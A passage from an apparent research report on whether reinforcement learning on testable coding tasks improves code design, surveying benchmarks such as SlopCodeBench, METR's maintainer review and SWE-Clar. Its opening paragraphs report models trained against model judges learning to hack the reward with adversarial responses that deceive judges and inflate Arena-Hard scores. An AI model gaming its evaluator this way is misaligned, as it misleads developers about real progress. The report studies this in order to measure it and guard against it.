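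Models trained with non-reasoning judges soon learned to hack the reward. Models trained with reasoning judges got high scores even from gpt-oss-120b, partly because they learned to write adversarial responses, which deceive a judge into giving a high score. These responses also fooled other model judges and scored well on Arena-Hard.

This is a serious problem for measuring progress in design. A company might train on one judge, evaluate with another, and reasonably believe the second is independent. If the same trick raises both judges' scores, the evaluation score can rise without any improvement that a person would notice. Yin and colleagues also used Arena-Hard, so their scores could be partly inflated in this way. If training on a reward model inflated the chat copy's score more than the mathematics copy's, the true transfer ratio would be higher than they measured.

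The rubric can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence could not answer, where an honest response has to admit this. In one case, a Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for stating a probability of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. Even a judge that applied this rubric perfectly would have rewarded a false answer.

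Something similar could easily happen with software requirements. The clinic manager never said whether late cancellations lose the deposit. A rubric with the criterion "implements a clear refund policy" would give full marks to a model that invents a policy and none to a model that asks the manager. A developer trying to improve how a model handles requirements could use that rubric and make the model worse at it.

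Developers can reduce these risks. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for K2.5 so that the model could not specialise in scoring well on one of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known ways of hacking model judges a model exploits when it trains against a particular judge. It aims to predict this so that developers can screen a judge before using it. Screening for known tricks is useful, but it can't rule out new ones. Blind comparisons by people who had no part in the reward remain the best protection.

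### When checkable tasks train the judge

So far, this report has counted a reward from a model judge as a direct reward for design. That classification is less clear if the judge got its skill from RLVR. Training on tests might improve a model's reasoning and so make it a better judge of architecture, and that judge might then teach another model to design. In that case, checkable tasks would have improved design indirectly, even though passing tests did not itself make programs tidier.

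Moonshot says it designed K2 so that attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards continually update the critic that judges open-ended work. It hopes that learning which answers are correct will also make the critic better at judging work that can't be checked. DeepSeek connects judging to training even more closely. In *DeepSeek-V4*, a single model both produces the work and judges it, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scores highly robust and that the method needs only a small set of human annotations, but its description gives no measurements to support either claim.

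If the indirect route works, the transfer ratio can be misleading. For example, training on tests alone might raise a model's design rating from 50 to 52. A direct design reward might raise it from 50 to 56 with a judge that never had RLVR, and to 60 with one that did. The transfer ratio would be 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 with the weaker judge and 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 with the stronger one. The ratio is lower with the stronger judge even though checkable tasks contributed more to design, because they did so by strengthening the direct reward.

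The four extra points would disappear if the developer stopped rewarding design, so they are not transfer in the ordinary sense. They would also disappear if the judge had never practised checkable tasks. A researcher could measure them by saving the judge before and after RLVR, then using each version to train an identical copy of a model. Designers who do not know which judge trained which copy should assess the results, because either judge might favour the copy it trained.

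There is only modest evidence that learning what is correct makes a model a good judge of design. Paul and colleagues' reward model learned little about readability from preferences about correctness, and Yang and colleagues improved their judge of web pages by training it on design itself. But neither group trained its judge with RLVR, which might teach more general habits, such as looking carefully before reaching a verdict.

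A model that judges its own work may also miss the same flaws it missed when designing. If it has not learned that elderly patients struggle to read thin grey text, it will write pages with such text and then approve them. Its standards come largely from pretraining unless people supply them through rubrics or annotations. Without that human input, self-judging is close to elicitation, which draws out what the model has already learned.

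The indirect route should therefore help more with architecture than with visual taste. A judge that reasons well can trace which parts of the booking system depend on the payment code and work out what a second branch would require. Those questions have answers, and practice on checkable tasks could plausibly make a judge better at finding them. Such practice won't help it decide whether this clinic should have a dark login page.

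## Released models: code structure and architecture

Most coding benchmarks run a program's tests only once, so they reveal little about how easy the program would be to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent write a program from a specification, then extend its own code several times as the specification changes.

The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python. The agent then has to add two more languages, matching by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally another three languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it, while one that gave each language its own parser only has to add parsers.

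The specifications describe only the program's external behavior. The agent chooses the internal structure and never sees the tests. At each checkpoint it gets its earlier code but not the conversation that produced it, so it has to understand the program by reading the code, as a new programmer would. This comes much closer than an ordinary test to showing whether the clinic's booking system could handle a second branch.

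### Erosion and verbosity

*Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity in functions that are too complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each decision, such as an "if".

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the booking system has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200 ÷ 240, or about 0.83. If the agent splits the large function into four simple ones, erosion falls to 0.

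*Verbosity* is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate code elsewhere in the program.

Both metrics take little computation and don't depend on whether the program works. But the cutoff is crude, because a function with a complexity of 11 counts in full while one with 10 isn't counted at all. Neither measures which parts of a program depend on which, so they reflect the tidiness of functions better than the architecture.

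### Results by model

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, each in its provider's own coding tool, with a plain instruction to solve the problem. No model completed any problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Those tests include ones from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make a model fail at every later checkpoint. The table instead gives the share of checkpoints at which a model passed all the new tests.

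| Model | New tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.3 Spark | 8.2% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4 | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 13.8% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
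| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.7% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Composer 2 | 16.3% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13.8% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Code structure improved along with test scores in OpenAI's main models, where erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49, but not in Anthropic's Opus models or Kimi. The Opus models passed slightly more tests, but their code became no less eroded. Kimi K2.6 passed the new tests at nearly twice as many checkpoints as Kimi K2.5, but its code was, if anything, worse on both measures. With only 36 problems, the small rises in these measures for Opus and Kimi could easily be chance.

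Across all 15 models, the correlation between tests passed and erosion is about −0.47, as expected if the two skills improve together. Without OpenAI's six models, the correlation is about +0.44. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models, but the change of sign means that one company's models account for the apparent link between passing tests and writing tidy code.

### Comparison with human code

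The latest version of the *SlopCodeBench* paper compares the agents with 473 open-source Python repositories. An earlier version used 48, so older accounts give different ratios. In the latest version, erosion averages 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averages 0.19 and 0.44. GPT 5.5 closes about 60% of the gap in erosion between GPT 5.2 Codex and the average repository. Among the repositories, popular projects are no tidier than obscure ones.

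The agents' code also gets worse as they extend it. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the repositories' histories. The average number of complex functions in an agent's program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Opus 4.7 handled command-line options in a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the model wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

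Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code as in the repositories, but this comparison is rough. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while each step in a repository's history runs from one sampled commit (a saved change) to the next and may contain much more or less work. The repositories are also mature programs, often far larger than anything the agents wrote.

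### What instructions can change

Three of the models also attempted the problems with instructions that listed wasteful habits to avoid. These instructions made a large difference:

| Model | Erosion, plain | Erosion, with instructions | Core tests passed, plain | Core tests passed, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 60.7% | 57.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 62.8% | 61.2% |
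| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 66.8% | 63.3% |

With the instructions, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository. GPT 5.3 Codex, an older model, produced less eroded code with the instructions than GPT 5.5 did without them. All three models could evidently write much tidier code than they usually did, which supports the elicitation explanation. A newer model's tidier code may partly reflect a change in what it does by default.

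With the instructions, each model passed slightly fewer core tests. The instructions mostly lowered the starting level of erosion and did not slow its growth. Only GPT 5.4 ended its problems with better code than it began with. Kadam found hardly any benefit from asking for quality in a single attempt at a short function. Complexity and a model judge's scores barely changed, and analyzers found more faults. A short function has less structure to get wrong, and Orlanski and colleagues' instructions describe habits very similar to the ones their verbosity measure counts.

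The size of this effect also weakens the comparison between companies, because coding tools contain their own instructions and OpenAI's models ran in a different tool from Anthropic's. The tool can also change between generations. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT 5.3 Codex ran in version 0.98.0 of OpenAI's Codex tool and GPT 5.5 in version 0.124.0. The instructions behind this effect lowered erosion by 0.22 to 0.28, and OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5 was 0.24. Better built-in instructions could therefore, in principle, explain most of OpenAI's improvement.

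### Thirteen current models

Part of Kadam's review compares newer models: three leading closed ones (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon), seven leading open ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and three weaker open ones. To measure how well they pass tests, Kadam used problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. The closed models solved 67% to 70% of these problems on the first attempt, the leading open models 41% to 62%, and the weaker ones 22% to 28%.

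| Quality of the code | Correlation with contest score |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
| Model judge's score for maintainability | 0.90 |
| Security issues per 1,000 lines | −0.97 |
| Working and secure code, on two benchmarks | 0.95 and 0.97 |
| Speed, on two benchmarks | 0.22 and 0.15 |

Models that pass more tests also write code that is easier to maintain and more secure, but their short functions don't run any faster. Kadam's only explanation is that quality follows capability. However, scores on two benchmarks where models speed up whole software projects correlated with scores on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, at 0.95 and 0.98. This may be because making a large project faster is a hard task with a checkable result, whereas a short function can pass its tests at almost any speed.

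The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 13 models. If the models were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.69 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.90, and about −0.44 to 0.65 for a correlation of 0.15, so speed might still be moderately related to passing tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged, but the analyzers' counts, which don't depend on a judge, show the same pattern.

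Kadam also reports a correlation of −0.97 between DeepSWE scores and erosion on SlopCodeBench, far stronger than the −0.47 across Orlanski and colleagues' models. The wider range of ability among Kadam's models probably explains much of the difference. Three of them can barely do such tasks, and mixing very weak models with very strong ones produces a high correlation on almost any measure of quality. Orlanski and colleagues mostly tested strong models of similar ability. The link may also have become stronger in the newest models.

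Two scores can be highly correlated across models and still be far apart. On SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents' changes to real projects work and are secure, models that did better on the functional tests also wrote safer code, but much of their working code still had security holes. Each leading model passed the functional tests on 38 to 44 percentage points more tasks than it passed the security tests. The corresponding gap on FrontierCode, which measures maintainability in whole projects, was only 1 to 8 points.

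### Why a correlation across models cannot identify the cause

Nearly every explanation of better design predicts that stronger models will write tidier code, so observing this pattern does little to show which explanation is right. Suppose three companies spend 1, 2 and 3 units on training. Each spends half on passing tests and half on a direct reward for readable code, and neither kind of training affects the other skill. Test scores and readability will still rise together perfectly. The same will happen if the richest company has the best pretraining. Developers disclose that they use several kinds of reward, so this problem is realistic.

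Comparing two models that share a base can be more informative than comparing many unrelated ones. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 and trained it with rewards for coding style as well as correct solutions. On SlopCodeBench, Composer 2 passed all the new tests at 16.3% of checkpoints, compared with 9.7% for Kimi K2.5. Erosion was 0.72 for both models, and verbosity was 0.44 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.45 for Composer 2.

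This result fits poorly with both main explanations. If either learning to pass tests or direct rewards for style made code tidier, Composer 2's erosion should have fallen. But Cursor may have rewarded qualities that these two measures miss, such as clear names. The two models also ran in different coding tools, and a model that implements more of the specification has more code to keep in order. Still, the result suggests a model can become much better at passing tests without any visible gain in structure.

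Vendor data show a similar pattern. According to Kadam, the software company Sonar analysed Java programs and reported that a newer model had a higher pass rate but more severe bugs. Kadam treats this analysis as weaker evidence than academic work. A related Sonar paper found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in the programs that passed. Sonar sells code analysis tools, so it has a reason to publicise faults that tests miss.

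### SWE-bench Verified and what its tests miss

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, was for years the standard measure of progress on real software. It no longer separates the best systems, since the leading one had reached 97% by September 2026, as Kadam notes. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because it considered the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that the problems had probably appeared in models' training data.

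Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were also incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. That would be 25 to 50 problems, but the leading system, which scores 97%, fails only 15. If the estimate is right, it passed at least ten faulty problems, perhaps by luck or from memory.

A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes PatchDiff, a tool that generates extra tests to expose differences in behaviour, so that a person can decide whether a passing patch is wrong. More tests like these would make the benchmark stricter about behaviour, but they would not show whether the project's maintainers would want the code.

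### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems, and decided whether to accept each one or request changes. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

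The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. METR used that figure to adjust for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model's adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers gave three main reasons:

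- The patch did not properly fix the problem, even though it passed.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- Its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

Only the last of these is a matter of taste, so the 24 points include both bad design and errors that the tests missed.

The changes between models are better evidence about the cause of progress than the overall gap. The table shows how many of the 95 problems each model's patches passed. It also gives METR's description of how each Claude model differs from the previous one, and how GPT-5 differs from the Claude models.

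| Model | Problems passed | Change or contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more passes, but also more passing patches that did not fix the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Substantially weaker code quality than the Claude models |

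From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, code quality improved while the number of problems passed hardly changed. GPT-5 passed about as many problems as Sonnet 4.5 but wrote code that maintainers liked much less. Both comparisons fit the view that something other than skill at passing tests, such as a direct reward or better training examples, determines the quality of a model's code. Training on checkable tasks could still have improved code quality, because Anthropic may have trained Sonnet 4.5 on many more such tasks without noticeably raising its score on these 95 problems.

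METR also estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean that quality is falling behind. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

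METR's ranking of the companies also differs from SlopCodeBench's, where OpenAI's newest models wrote less eroded code than Anthropic's. OpenAI may have caught up after METR's tests, which included nothing newer than Sonnet 4.5. The two studies also measure different things, because a maintainer can reject a patch for ignoring local conventions even if every function in it is simple.

METR does not regard its result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The study also provides little evidence about architecture, because the human patches in its sample changed about 17 lines on average, and patches that small usually involve few decisions about how to divide a program.

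### What models know about architecture

Researchers have tested models on architecture more directly by asking them questions about it, asking them to design a system, and checking whether they follow someone else's design.

*SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) contains 2,154 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as design patterns, architectural styles and the qualities a system needs. Eleven models each answered between 89.3% and 94.2% of them correctly, while guessing would give 25%. Small, cheap models did almost as well as large ones.

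The models were weakest on questions about choosing a solution to meet a particular requirement, where they averaged 89.5% without worked examples. Their scores on these questions also fell as the descriptions got longer. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored 94.9% on the shortest and 87.8% on the longest. Santilli and colleagues think that longer descriptions contain more plausible but wrong options. Real projects have much longer descriptions. The researchers also warn that the benchmark tests knowledge that a good architect needs, not the quality of open-ended design decisions.

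GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on SAKE without worked examples (93.95% and 93.57%), but their erosion on SlopCodeBench was 0.51 and 0.75. Both models apparently know what good structure is, so knowledge can't explain the differences in the code that models write. The two models differ in how often they produce good structure, at least with the tools and instructions they had.

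### Designing from requirements

*Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to produce the design itself, by writing a diagram of a system's components and their relations from a structured list of requirements. The benchmark has 68 projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub, each with a reference diagram made by people. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each alone and inside three agent systems.

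The designs included 67% to 85% of the components in the reference diagrams. They were far less accurate on relations between components, such as which one calls which. The F1 score for relations never exceeded 0.18, where 1 is perfect. The most common error was adding a relation that was not in the reference.

These scores make the designs look worse than they are. Requirements usually allow several reasonable architectures, and a model that chooses a different one loses points for every relation. Li and colleagues found that 28% of a sample of missing relations could not have been worked out from the requirements. But when they counted only the relations that followed directly from the requirements, the overall F1 score reached only about 0.11.

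A model judge also rated the designs from 1 to 5. GPT-5 working alone scored highest for sound architecture (3.39) and for how well a reader could trace the design back to the requirements (2.57). The system with the most accurate relations in its diagrams scored lower on both, so resemblance to the reference and the judge's opinion of quality are quite different standards. The judge's scores were within one point of the human reviewers' about 73% of the time, which is only moderate agreement on a five-point scale.

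### Following somebody else's architecture

Following an architecture is easier to check than inventing one. Canedo gave six models the same design for a small task management system with seven components and six strict rules. Canedo wrote the design in five formats, from ordinary prose to typed code. The format hardly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores ranged from 8.33 to 8.50 out of 10, but it mattered much more for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the required routes (the addresses at which the program accepts requests) from the prose version and 100% from a version with typed interfaces.

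The requirement to notify a task's assignee when a user comments on the task caused trouble in every format, because the rules forbid the comment service from querying the task service to identify the assignee. Some attempts solved this cleanly, and others silently broke the rule. This is typical of architecture in practice, since rules that are usually easy to follow become harder to follow when they make a feature inconvenient to build.

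*Constraint Decay*, a study by Dente and colleagues that Canedo summarises, measured how much such rules lower models' performance. It kept the description of a program's outward behaviour fixed and added more and more architectural constraints. Across 80 tasks and seven models, performance fell by an average of 30 percentage points. If good structure also lowers performance this much when a model chooses the structure itself, a reward for passing tests will discourage good structure. But a model may work better with a structure it chooses than with imposed rules.

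Feedback on the architecture may help. Canedo also describes CodeSpec, in which programs check the architecture while the model writes the code. On complex tasks, 71.8% of attempts passed with these checks, compared with 43.8% when the model had only a written description.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took several of these tests, so its results show how much the answer depends on the question:

| What the test measures | Claude Sonnet 4.6's result |
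|---|---|
| Knowledge of architecture | 93.7% of questions correct |
| Following a prescribed architecture | 8.3 to 8.5 out of 10 |
| Designing from requirements, working alone | 85% of components covered; F1 of 0.08 for relations |
| Extending its own program | New tests passed at 16.8% of checkpoints; erosion of 0.75 |

The scales aren't comparable, and Sonnet 4.6 judged the second row. But the model seems to do worse as it has to make more of the decisions and build on them for longer. A company could therefore report near-perfect architectural knowledge for a model whose programs are still hard to extend.

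None of these architecture tests follows a series of models over several years. Adnan, Gupta and colleagues have started a shared platform and public leaderboard that could make this possible, *ArchBench* (2026), with five tasks from earlier research. However, the measures it takes from that research are poor guides to design. It scores written records of design decisions by comparing the model's wording with the original record, so a better decision in different words can score badly. It scores some other tasks by running tests, which measure only whether the software works. Adnan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to add models as judges.

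### Evidence from real projects

If coding models had become good at structure, projects that use them should stay reasonably well structured. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a 2026 study by He, Miller and colleagues that Kadam summarises, examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor's code editor. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in these projects with the change over the same period in projects that did not adopt Cursor, to remove trends that affect all projects alike.

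Development sped up a lot after projects adopted the AI tool, but the gain faded. Analyzer warnings and code complexity also rose substantially and stayed high. One would expect this if programmers accepted code that works today but is harder to extend later, although teams that write more code in a short time might see the same effect without AI. The study compares projects with and without the tool, not different generations of models, so it can't show whether newer models do less damage.

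The human repositories that Orlanski and colleagues collected provide a weaker check. For 321 of them, the researchers could compare commits from before and after January 2024, about when AI assistance became common. The code was more eroded afterwards in 59% of these projects, but the typical increase was only 0.014, about half of what an agent adds at a single checkpoint. Old code tends to erode anyway, so AI may not have caused even this small increase. Human programmers may also be repairing much of what the models write before it reaches the project, so the finished code may be poor evidence of the models' own sense of structure.

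## Released models: requirements and interface judgement

Successive models can get steadily better at meeting requirements for years before one meets all of them in a single program. A researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, found this by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment. In the experiment, a small neural network classifies a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong one. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

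GPT-3's output soon drifted off the task. GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholders for the hardest parts. One of o1's three attempts contained a real debate. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents work toward the same goal. From GPT-5 onward most attempts largely succeeded, and by GPT-5.6 all three did. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but counting only complete successes would have made the ability seem to appear suddenly with GPT-5.

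### Why a pass-or-fail measure hides progress

Arithmetic explains most of this effect. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements, and meeting one doesn't change its chance of meeting the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A pass-or-fail score barely changes when a model goes from 50% to 80%, even though that is a large improvement. The smaller improvement from 80% to 99% takes the model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. A pass-or-fail reward has the same weakness in training.

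This was a single task, and the same person chose the requirements and counted how many each attempt met. A different list could have given a smoother or more abrupt curve. The 2018 paper is also well known, so newer models' training data may include more about it. And the requirements describe a correct program, so the results provide little evidence about taste.

The models up to GPT-4o came before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and before the expansion of RLVR that Karpathy dates to 2025. The early gains therefore probably came mostly from better pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF. RLVR could have produced much of the later improvement, including the jump in complete successes.

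### Building a whole program from a brief

In newer benchmarks, coding agents write a complete program, which requires many more decisions than repairing an existing one. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 17 tasks, each with a requirements document, a list of the functions and commands the program must provide, and an empty folder. The agents chose their own architecture, and a task counted as solved only if the program passed every hidden test.

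GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in another tool, OpenCode, and the two weakest models solved one each. Scores varied with the coding tool. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 tasks in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 in Claude Code. Each pairing of model and tool had only one run per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

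Across all the models, 121 runs produced a program that failed at least one test, but 95 of those programs passed at least 90% of the tests. In one of GPT-6 Astra's two failures, the program passed 505 of 507 tests. Another 51 runs never got a complete test result, usually because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. All these failures count the same in the score, although a program with one missing rule is much more useful than no program.

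These results probably overstate the models' skill at architecture. The first 11 tasks came from well-known open-source projects, and the models had very likely seen the original code. Passing every test also doesn't mean that anyone would want to maintain the program. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found that agents did substantially worse at writing a complete Python library from a single document than at repairing or completing existing code. It lists architecture and consistency between files among the remaining difficulties.

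*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) is closer to what the clinic manager would ask for. It contains written specifications for 100 web applications. Tran and colleagues test the finished applications with an automated agent, which opens each one in a browser and works through a series of steps, more than 10,000 across all the applications. GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the paper's 16 models, completing 61.8% of the workflows. On the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1* (2026), dated 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 93.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 92.4% and Gemini 4 Argon with 91.9%. The benchmark may have changed between the two sets of results, so the difference measures progress only roughly, but it is large enough that the models have probably improved a lot.

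The paper also reports evidence against easy transfer from repairing existing software to building new software. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench, which tests repairs, but 42.7 points apart at building whole applications. If repair skill carried over fully, the two models should have been closer at building applications. MiniMax may have trained its model more narrowly on repairs. Alternatively, leaked SWE-bench problems may have raised its score, in which case the two models were never equally good at repairs.

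### When existing software answers the questions

Models can now do very large programming jobs quickly if somebody has already settled how the software should behave. In July 2026, AI models translated Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust in about a week. The old version already defined nearly everything the new one should do, and a programmer can run both versions and compare the results. Similarly, a clinic that wanted its booking system rewritten in another language would not need to decide its refund policy again, because the current system already implements it.

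Willison describes a similar case, in which an agent made a codebase 53% faster on benchmarks, although hundreds of people had worked on it for 20 years. The agent generated many possible improvements and tested them one at a time. Willison says the work would not have been possible without the project's 974 existing tests.

Such projects show impressive progress on checkable tasks, but they aren't evidence that models can work out what a client wants. The size of a job is a poor guide to how much judgement it needs. A small booking system for a manager who hasn't thought about refunds may need more judgement than a port of Bun.

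### Asking for missing requirements

*SWE-Clar*, the benchmark based on Upwork jobs, tests how well models find missing requirements. The model first questions a simulated client, with no limit on length. Li and colleagues then start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the model builds the software, and in the other it answers questions about what the client wants. The second run lets researchers tell a misunderstanding from a programming mistake.

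| Model | Tasks with every test passed | Individual requirements met | Score for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8 |
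| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2 |

GPT-6 Astra understood the clients better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, by more than the margin of error. This looks like real progress on a hard-to-verify skill, but Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help write the tasks, questions and tests, which may have given it an advantage. Across the nine models, understanding the clients correlates strongly with passing the tests (0.89), but the correlation doesn't show which kind of training improved either skill.

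The models' main weakness was in knowing what to ask. When they stopped asking, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Only 3% to 6% of a model's answers about disclosed requirements were incorrect, although others were incomplete. GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest of the nine models at building software, passed 71% of the tasks when it had the full requirements from the start, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, passed 67% when it had to ask for them. Asking good questions can therefore improve results as much as using a much stronger model.

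A model can also understand a requirement and still fail to build it. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, each model gave a correct answer in one run but wrote failing code in the other. Models can also omit requirements when they design a system. In the benchmark of architecture diagrams by Li, Zhang and colleagues, which used a model as judge, the designs covered just under 70% of the requirements, but only 49% to 58% of those that matter most for the architecture, even though the models had all of them in writing. These averages include some fairly weak models.

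Li and colleagues found that the two models they tested did worse when they could also ask questions while they worked, as a human programmer would. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Both also understood the requirements less well by the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the models confused old assumptions with new answers. The models may also have started coding before they knew enough to ask good questions.

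### Guessing and feedback

These results may overstate how often models ask questions in ordinary use, because *SWE-Clar* instructs the model to clarify important details. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of this skill, likewise instructs the agent to ask if a request is ambiguous or lacks critical details. A model that is good at asking questions when instructed to may still tend to guess without that instruction.

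*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used combinations of model and tool on 69 kinds of task in running and maintaining computer systems. It kept the safe action the same while varying how clearly the instruction stated the goal and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the target was ambiguous, agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour, whereas a careful engineer would ask more questions when a wrong guess could delete every patient's appointments. This result would be expected if training had rewarded finished work but not questions, but it doesn't show that training was the cause.

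Feedback on a finished version seems to help more than answers during the work. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), eight models built web applications from vague requests, and a simulated user then told them what to change. The vagueness made the first versions substantially worse, but three rounds of feedback closed most of the gap. A complaint about an existing page may be easier to act on than an answer about a page that hasn't been built. Giving feedback at this stage would also suit real clients, who often don't know what they want until they see something.

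The models that built the best first versions in *Asuka-Bench* were not consistently the best at repairing them, so practice at getting a program right on the first attempt may not teach a model much about responding to a client. The benchmarks also understate how hard clients are to work with, because a simulated client has the complete requirements and doesn't change them. The clinic manager may contradict herself, or learn halfway through that the doctors want something else.

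### Rejecting correct programs

A model should be able to check what it has built against what the client asked for. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with more than 700 short programming problems, each with one correct program and one faulty program. Five models had to decide, without running a program, whether it met its written description. The table shows how often three of them rejected correct programs on HumanEval.

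| Model | Verdict only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |

Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict and repair any faults made it reject nearly three times as many correct programs. Its acceptance of faulty programs fell slightly, from 2.4% to none. Asking a model for repairs apparently encourages it to find faults, even in correct programs.

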